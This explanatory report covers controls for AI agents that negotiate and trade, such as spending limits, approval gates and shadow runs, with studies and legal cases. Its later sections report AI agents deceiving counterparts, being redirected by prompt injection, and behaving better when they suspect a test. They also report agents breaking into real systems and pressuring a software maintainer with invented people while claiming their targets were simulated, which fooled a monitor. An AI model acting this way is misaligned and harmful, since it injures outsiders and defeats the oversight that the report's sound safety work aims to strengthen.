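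Bad bargains explain little of this loss. SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the store and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter also found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, which can prevent foolish purchases, so the store is a poor test of what an unsupervised agent would do.

The agents' dealings with workers carry more risk for outsiders. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers without human help, Fortune (2026) reports. A candidate may quit another job because of such an offer, and withdrawing it even a day later would not restore the old job. At the San Francisco store, Andon Labs itself employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so they don't depend on Luna's promises or its bank balance.

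The café's mistakes with suppliers were milder. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account of orders for 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Neither order would have broken a spending limit. Nobody had asked the baristas, who would have refused both orders immediately.

### Taking the first offer

Claudius bargained with people who enjoyed tricking it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied markets in which both sides use agents. Their team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. Its success depends on

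customer's gain = (value of the order × fit) − price paid

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing.

The models tested included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the search tool gave them the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, and worse still with more results. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

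Every model favoured the first proposal it received. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first of three proposals 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This habit harms the customer when prices differ, though not when the proposals are equally good, as they were in a related test of search rankings. Suppose three restaurants each independently quote a random price, with every price between $10 and $20 equally likely. A customer whose agent takes the first quote would pay $15 on average, compared with $12.50 for the cheapest of the three.

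A person asked to approve the $15 meal would probably agree, because nothing about it looks wrong and they can't see the two quotes the agent didn't wait for. A better control is a payment tool that stays locked until the agent has collected three proposals or ten minutes have passed, then shows all the proposals it received to whoever approves the payment. The customer waits a few minutes longer and occasionally loses an offer that expires.

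The businesses' agents also tried to cheat, with fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but prompt injection often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people should keep control of critical actions until agents have earned more trust. This is fairly easy in their market, because proposal and payment are separate steps and a person can intervene between them.

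### Over budget and below cost

An agent can also accept a deal that its instructions rule out. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate simulated sales of real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o, and had to stay above it. The buyer's agent was given a budget and told never to exceed it, and not to reveal it unless necessary. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the only correct outcome is no deal.

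The rates for six of the models were:

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it went over its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. These averages understate the problem for people with little money, because all the violations happened at the three budgets below the retail price.

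All nine models are now old, and current ones should exceed their budgets less often. But even GPT-6 Astra made some unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests, so an operator can't yet rely on the model to enforce the spending limit.

Generous budgets led some buyers to pay more than the listed retail price, although they could have bought the item at that price. Zhu and colleagues read the conversations and found that often the seller asked early on what the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent told it despite the instruction, and the seller then raised its offer towards that figure. A payment system that enforced the budget would have allowed all of these purchases, because they were within it.

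Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the least generous. Part of this gap arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount. The rest suggests that an operator should tell the agent a budget below the true maximum.

### Sixty-nine people and 186 deals

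In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market with real goods, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. Their agents then bargained on Slack, each with $100 to spend. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, and Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

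Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12–13% per deal. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

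The people who got worse deals did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A signature gate would probably not have stopped the poor prices, because these same people would have been the ones signing.

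Requiring a signature would have caught other mistakes. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would presumably have refused immediately. Signing would not have taken much of anyone's time. If both parties had signed each deal, there would have been 372 signatures, or between five and six per person over the week.

Signing would not have stopped the agents from making things up while they negotiated. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. It had invented this, apparently because it was imitating the way people write online. Nobody lost anything, but an agent could make up a rival bidder in the same way.

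### A price limit the agent can't break

A price limit, which is an exposure cap on a single bargain, works best in the software that completes the deal, where the agent can't change it. For a shop, that is the checkout, and for a buyer, it is the card or payment service. Under Google's payment protocol for agents, which Bansal and colleagues mention, users sign "mandates" that record what they have authorised. A payment company can then check a purchase against the mandate instead of relying only on the agent's word.

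Such a limit would have blocked every over-budget payment in Zhu and colleagues' test. But the agent may already have agreed to the price before it tries to pay. If an agent agrees to buy a car for $11,000 and its card refuses anything above $10,000, the seller may still claim that there is a contract. The limit therefore has to apply to the agent's acceptance message as well as to the payment.

The operator also has to decide whether to tell the agent the limit. An agent that knows the limit can reveal it, as many of Zhu and colleagues' buyers did. The operator can instead give the agent a lower target and keep the true maximum in a separate program that reports only whether a given price is acceptable. The agent then can't reveal the maximum, but a patient seller could still find it by trying different prices. Each answer can halve the range, so ten are enough to locate a limit to the nearest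 dollar within a range of $1,024. The program should therefore allow only two or three checks per negotiation, although this will sometimes lose a deal that another check would have saved.

### Proposing without accepting

Another control lets the agent discuss terms but reserves acceptance for a person. If the agent sends a firm offer and the other side accepts it, there may be a contract before anyone has signed, so every offer should say that nothing is agreed until a named person confirms it. An internal rule saying this is not enough. When a company presents someone as its negotiator, the law often lets the other side assume that person has the usual authority unless it has been told otherwise, and a court may well treat an AI agent's offers the same way.

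Limited authority can even help in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who can't concede is often in a stronger position than one who can. A buyer's agent that truthfully says it can't go above $9,000 gives the seller little reason to keep pushing. But a seller who expects a second round with a person may save the last concession until then.

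How much time a person's involvement takes depends on where it comes. Suppose a purchase takes twelve messages from the buyer's agent, and it takes a person two hours to get to each request for approval:

| What the person approves | Added delay | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | 24 hours | Any harmful message, and the final deal |
| The first offer and the final deal | 4 hours | A bad opening offer and a bad final deal |
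| The final deal only | 2 hours | A bad final deal |

If the approver works eight hours a day, those 24 hours take up three working days, and the goods may have gone to someone else by then. Asking twelve times can also cause approval fatigue. Asking for one approval at the end is far quicker and lets the approver see the whole bargain at once. An outbox can't help here because a dialogue can't be queued up to send later.

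But by the time a person signs, the agent has sent eleven messages that nobody checked. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a van and the seller would take $8,000. They might have settled at about $9,000, but the buyer's agent mentions the $10,000 limit and the seller asks for $9,900. The signer sees a price within the budget and may well approve it. If they refuse, the seller still knows the buyer's limit. The best remedy is to buy from someone else, which works only if there is a similar van and the two sellers don't talk.

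A false claim is a little easier to fix. If the agent has invented a rival quote of $8,200, a signer who reads the whole conversation can correct the claim before the seller acts on it. If the signer sees only the final terms, they will accept a price the agent got by lying, and the seller may later be able to cancel the contract because of the lie.

The other side may also act before the deal is signed. An agent might write "we'll take 500 units" to a supplier, who then orders the materials. If the signer refuses two hours later, the supplier has already spent the money, and a court might make the buyer cover it. If the agent says clearly that nothing is final yet, the supplier is less likely to order early and would have a weaker claim if it did.

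An operator can reduce these risks without approving every message by hand. An automatic filter could check each message in seconds for quoted prices, claims about rivals and words of commitment, and send only the messages containing them to a person for approval. If three of the twelve messages needed approval, including the final one, the delay would be six hours. The filter would miss hints, such as an agent's statement that its budget is "close to five figures".

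A cooling-off period works much like a send delay, because the deal stands unless someone cancels within, say, 24 hours. But the right to cancel is worth money. If both sides can cancel and the market price of a $500 graphics card rises to $560 overnight, the seller will be tempted to back out. If only the buyer can cancel, the seller may ask for a higher price.

### When an agent's promise binds its operator

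In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88, the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website. A correct statement of the policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site over another.

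The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their loss. The airline had to pay because Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought tickets. Someone who knows that a claim is false can't win on this ground, so the employees who jokingly pressed Claudius for free tungsten would have had a weak case. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a more capable agent.

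Two electronic agents can also form a contract even if no person was aware of the terms, under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted since 1999. An operator therefore can't escape a deal merely because nobody reviewed it. In California, companies can no longer avoid civil liability by saying that the AI acted autonomously (Vogel, 2026, *EqualAI CEO*), but they can still use other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable.

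Courts sometimes release a party from a contract made by an obvious mistake, but it is hard to count on this. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to do so, because completed trades were irreversible under its own terms and the programmer for the trader who profited had not known of any mistake when writing the program. A shop whose agent sells a $200 cube for $2 has a better chance of undoing the sale if the buyer plainly knew the price was an error.

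### Whom cancellation protects

Section 10 of the American act lets an individual avoid a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 cubes instead of 10, but only if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

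The rule gives sellers a good reason to have their agents repeat each order and ask the customer to confirm it. Most customers will then notice the extra zero, and those who miss it can no longer use the rule because they had a chance to check the order.

Section 10 doesn't help a shop whose own agent makes the mistake. It may not help customers who send an agent either, because it covers errors made by the individual. Vogel describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant to look for available tables at restaurants. It booked one, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Because the assistant made the error, it is unclear whether section 10 would apply. A restaurant that has turned away other diners also has a fair claim to some compensation.

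Consumer law has its own cooling-off periods. In the European Union, a consumer who buys online from a business generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers' websites have had to include a button for withdrawing. The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, or hotel rooms and restaurant tables booked for a particular date. The comparable US federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but it covers sales at the buyer's home and similar places, not online shopping.

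Legal cancellation is therefore a compensating action that mainly protects individuals who buy from businesses. It returns the goods and the money, often at the seller's expense. A European whose agent buys the wrong shoes can usually send them back, but a firm whose agent sells shoes has to honour most of the agent's bad prices and accept returns as well, so the firm has more reason to set limits before the agent starts negotiating. In a sale between private individuals, neither side usually has a right to cancel. If the man with two snowboards had bought the second from a stranger, he would have needed the stranger's agreement to get his money back.

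## Shadow mode: running an agent without letting it act

A firm usually has to honour the bad prices its agent agrees to, so it helps to know, before the agent deals with customers, how often it will agree to them. Shadow mode provides an estimate without any risk to outsiders, as long as nothing the agent does reaches them. However, it tests the agent only in situations created by people, not in those the agent's own actions would create.

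### How a shadow run works

The operator's software copies each incoming message, price or record to the agent. The agent can look things up as usual, but when it calls a tool that would change something, the software stores the call instead of running it. A person handles the case without seeing the stored call. Later a reviewer compares the call with what the person did. If they differ, the reviewer decides whether the agent's version was harmful, better or just different. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of trial for high-risk uses of language models.

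Hiding the agent's proposals matters because people may copy them. In medicine, where shadow runs are called silent trials, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that close agreement between a model and the clinicians who see its output can indicate overreliance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and little consistency in what researchers mean by the term.

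In a good shadow run, the operator writes the rules before seeing any results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a run for a monitor that checks an agent's output for faults that look plausible. On the first day, the monitor raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that roughly ten sources repeat for good reason, and in live use it would have raised the same alarm every day. The developers fixed the monitor's rule that day and then began the 26-day window they had registered in advance, which passed without an alarm.

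Starting the count after the fix was the right choice, since the earlier record belonged to a different monitor. But 26 quiet days are almost no evidence that the monitor catches real faults, because there may have been none to catch. The evidence for that comes from an offline test, in which the monitor caught all six planted faults. A monitor that catches only 61% of such faults would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

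### What a clean record shows

Suppose reviewers find no harmful proposal in *n* independent cases. If the agent's true share of harmful proposals is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,000 cases, the bound is about 0.3%. The true share may be much lower, but the record can't rule out 30 harmful actions in the next 10,000.

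| Cases without a harmful proposal | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions still possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The same arithmetic can guide the move to limited live action. If the agent may act alone on *m* cases after *n* clean ones in shadow mode, the expected number of harmful actions is at most about 3*m* ÷ *n*. To keep this below one, the operator should allow fewer than *n* ÷ 3 live cases, so 1,000 clean cases would justify about 330 live ones.

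Utah has a rule of roughly this form for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and doctors review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients after they are made. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that a 10% sample will be checked in the second phase. Finding no errors in all 1,000 cases would put the bound at 0.3%, while finding none in a sample of 100 would leave it at 3%.

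The first phase is an approval gate, but it yields the same kind of comparison as a shadow run. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommendations. Because the second doctor saw only the disagreements, this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

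The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors called 31% of those refusals overly cautious, so about 9% of all requests were false blocks. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the tuned system's errors would have to be counted again. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incident after about three months. In August 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

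The bound is also too optimistic if the cases resemble each other. A thousand emails of only 50 kinds provide about as much evidence as 50 independent cases, for which the bound is 5.8%. The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful proposal. If they spotted only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a clean record of 1,000 cases would be compatible with a harmful share of 2.2%. Reviewers of a shadow record should do better because they have more time than someone answering prompts, but they will also get bored.

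### A support desk and a hospital

No public account of a language-model agent in customer service, medicine or finance seems to report a true shadow run's length, agreement rate and cost along with the faults that appeared after launch. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes an agent at T-Tech, a Russian company, that handles customers' requests by clicking through the company's support software and writing in its chat.

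In the first stage, the only silent one, the company recorded its human operators' actions for about a week, and the team trained a small model to predict their next action. On recorded sessions, the model picked the same type of action as the operator 79% of the time, and the same action in every detail 65% of the time. In the second stage, operators saw the model's proposals and accepted or corrected them. They accepted 87% of clicks and 92% of transfers to a colleague, but only 51% of messages to customers.

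Operators sometimes rejected acceptable proposals. The team analysed 9,370 rejections from four days and attributed 37% of them to operators' preferences or to optional steps. An operator who counts every rejection as an error will therefore keep an agent in shadow mode longer than necessary.

T-Tech then trained a second model on the operators' decisions to predict whether they would accept an action. The agent acts alone only when the predicted chance of acceptance is high enough. In the paper's example, the target is that operators would accept at least 90% of these actions. If problems appear in one topic, such as many corrections at the end of sessions, the software again requires operators' approval, but only for that topic.

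In a week-long live test with about 15,500 customers in each group, the agent handled 45% of sessions without an operator. Average operator time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, and blind graders found no significant change in quality. Averages like these can hide a few serious failures, and Borovkov and colleagues warn that the models can get worse on rare cases without visibly affecting overall figures.

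People still do all the work during a shadow run, so the firm forgoes the saving of 88 seconds per customer. For 1,000 customers, that is about 24 hours of operators' time. To get the bound down to one harmful action in 10,000, the firm would have to forgo about 735 hours and pay reviewers as well.

The better evidence on properly silent runs comes from medical AI. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatments that stimulate the immune system. It ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. It matched human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of notes, on their cause in 87% and on how certain the diagnosis was in 83%. It did worse than in tests on older records because the mix of patients and the way doctors wrote their notes had changed. Testing only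 on older records would have missed this decline.

The silent run also took work. The system produced 36 judgements per note, and at five minutes per note, a reviewer would have needed 74 hours to check the whole set. The system's task was much easier to test than an email agent's, because it only labelled notes and never had to deal with anyone's reaction.

Some faults appear only once people depend on the output. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, a language model reviews clinicians' decisions and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda ran the tool silently for a comparison group to record which warnings those clinicians would have seen. In live use, slow computer systems often delayed the warnings, a problem nobody had noticed in testing before launch. A silent run can log such delays, but it can't show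 how they affect a clinician who is waiting for the answer during a patient's visit.

Companies discover other faults with live customers that they could have found before launch. Salesforce found that its support agent mistook a question about the "live chat" product for a demand to speak to a human, and once recommended a competitor. A shadow run on real messages would have had a good chance of exposing both mistakes, because each was in the agent's answer to something a customer had already written.

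### The missing reply

Silent trials work best for predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long each of 1,052 patients would stay. Clinicians never saw the predictions, so the model could not affect when patients left, and the researchers could check every prediction against the actual length of stay.

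Shadow mode can't show how a person would have replied to a message the agent proposed but didn't send. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and asks for a refund. The agent proposes a $20 voucher, but the human refunds the order, and the customer says thank you. The record can't show whether she would have accepted the voucher or asked for $50, or whether the agent would have kept raising its offer to $200. The agent's next proposal is then based on the human's refund instead of its own offer.

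A shadow run of a ten-message conversation therefore tests the agent's first move from ten different points. The conversation follows the agent's own path only as long as the human sends what the agent would have sent. If the human would have sent the agent's message 51% of the time, as at T-Tech, and each agreement were independent, the agent would reach its fifth message on its own path in 0.51⁴ ≈ 7% of conversations. Those are probably the easiest conversations, because everyone would write the same thing in them.

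This limitation affects bargaining most. A seller who wants to learn a buyer's limit will push harder if the buyer carelessly hints at it, but in a shadow run the seller is talking to a person who may never give such a hint. Prompt injection has the same problem. An attacker who gets replies from a human can't discover which wording works on the agent, so a shadow run includes few of the repeated, adapted attacks that the agent will face once it is live.

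A second language model can supply the missing replies by playing the customer and responding to what the agent wrote. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) uses these simulated conversations to screen new service agents before they deal with real customers. Gupta (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, reports a strong correlation between simulated scores and live results at Nubank, a digital bank. This correlation supports using simulation to choose the better of two agents, but it is weaker evidence about rare harm, because simulated customers are only as devious or confused as their designers make them.

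### Evidence from self-driving cars

Researchers who build self-driving cars have measured how far the two kinds of test can disagree. In a test on recorded drives, the software proposes a path and scores well if it stays close to where the human driver went. In an interactive simulation, the software steers, and the next scene depends on what it did. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored the same planners both ways, out of 100:

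| Planner | Recorded drives | Interactive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that sees only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Simple rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance | 38 | 77 |
| Improved rule that also simulates several paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| The human driver's own path, replayed | 100 | 80 |

The learned model did best of the three planners on recordings, although it had no information about other cars. Most drivers carry on along the road over a few seconds, so extending the car's current motion nearly matches what the driver did. In the simulation, the model's small errors added up because each one changed the position it had to continue from. The rule-based planner drove well but differently from the human, which lowered its score on the recordings.

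Even matching the human perfectly did not guarantee a high score. The human's own path scored only 80, because the simulated cars around it reacted instead of behaving as the real cars had on the day.

More recently, *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem when it compared several systems that drive from camera images in a simulator. The system that stayed closest to the recorded path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, completed 16% of its test routes successfully. Another, with an average error of 1.01 metres, completed 33%.

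*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. The method starts with a recorded drive, generates views from other positions the car might have reached, and tests the software on those views as well. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in the results of interactive tests, compared with 70% for the best earlier method based on recordings. An operator could do something similar with an email agent by replacing the human's last message in a real conversation with the agent's and having a model write a few possible replies.

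The comparison with driving has limits. A car corrects its course many times a second, so it has far more chances to compound an error than an agent that sends six messages. But an agent is more likely than a car to encounter people who are trying to cheat it.

### Paper trading

Paper trading, with its simulated orders, is shadow mode for markets. The missing reply here is the market's reaction to the order.

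Suppose the agent tries to buy 5,000 shares when the best price on offer is $10.00. A simple paper account records a purchase of all 5,000 at that price. In the real market, there may be only 1,000 shares for sale at $10.00, and another 1,000 at each of $10.05, $10.10, $10.15 and $10.20. The agent would pay $10.10 on average, or $500 more in total than its record shows, and would probably lose a similar amount when it sold.

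Traders often estimate this effect with a square-root rule:

price movement caused by an order ≈ typical daily price movement × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 10% moves it by about 0.6%. A strategy that makes 0.4% per trade on paper could therefore make money with a small account and lose money with a large one, even though its paper record would be the same for both.

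Paper accounts can also overstate an agent's results on orders that wait for a better price. Some count an order to buy at $9.90 as filled as soon as the price touches $9.90. On an exchange, other orders at that price may be ahead in the queue, and the agent is most likely to get its shares when the price is about to fall further.

The distortion is minor for a small account in a busy market. The models that lost real money in Nof1's contests would probably have lost about as much on paper, because $10,000 accounts hardly move the price of bitcoin. The distortion is severe for thinly traded assets, such as the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away, which the recipient could sell for only a fraction of their market value. And when thousands of customers run the same model, their combined real orders would move the price, even though each customer's paper record can look fine.

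### When the agent thinks nothing is real

An agent can often work out that it is in a shadow run. For example, it sends an email, the tool returns "recorded", and no reply comes. If the model behaves differently when it thinks its actions have no effect, the run's record is misleading.

Some models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, misbehaviour increased in some of the audits. A shadow record from a model like this would understate how much it misbehaves when its actions are real.

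An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 suggests that models can also behave worse when they believe a situation isn't real. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In two incidents, the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the systems they had reached were simulated.

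Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had stated that the systems or people involved were fake. That was true in this simulation, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates can't be applied to real work.

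It is tempting to conclude that the models did harm because they thought nothing was real. Anthropic said roughly that in July, but has since withdrawn it. Researchers reran parts of the original incidents with altered evidence, and the three models they studied most closely responded differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 was hardly affected by signs that its target was real. At one decision point, such signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued in about 45% of reruns either way. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon its original route.
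- An unreleased research model did depend on the belief. When the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, it backed off every time. When the sentence said that everything was simulated, it never did.
- Claude Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and assumed it had permission. More evidence of reality changed nothing, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

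Mythos 5's claim that "this is a simulation" therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its steps.

The agent should have the same instructions and permissions in shadow mode as it will have live, and nobody should tell it that mistakes don't count. Telling it once, at launch, that its actions are now real may lose its effect as the agent works. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

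Reviewers should also judge a proposed action before reading the agent's reasons for it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. It covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

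In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages and files to other real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

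The behaviour began on July 25, and staff discovered it on July 28 through a general alert about unusual network traffic. They stopped every run within about an hour. AISI says that dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

Neither organisation was running its agents in shadow mode, although both were studying what agents would do rather than asking them to do anything for an outsider. The same was true of the test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In a shadow run, the software that carries out tool calls would have stored the messages instead of sending them, whatever the agent believed about them. That would have been difficult for AISI, because an agent may download a tool and post a message through the same website, and the software has to allow the download but hold the message.

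Telling an agent that nothing is real, or that there is no internet, doesn't prevent its tools from acting on the outside world. Before a shadow run starts, the operator can have those tools try to send a message to an address the operator controls, and check that it doesn't arrive.
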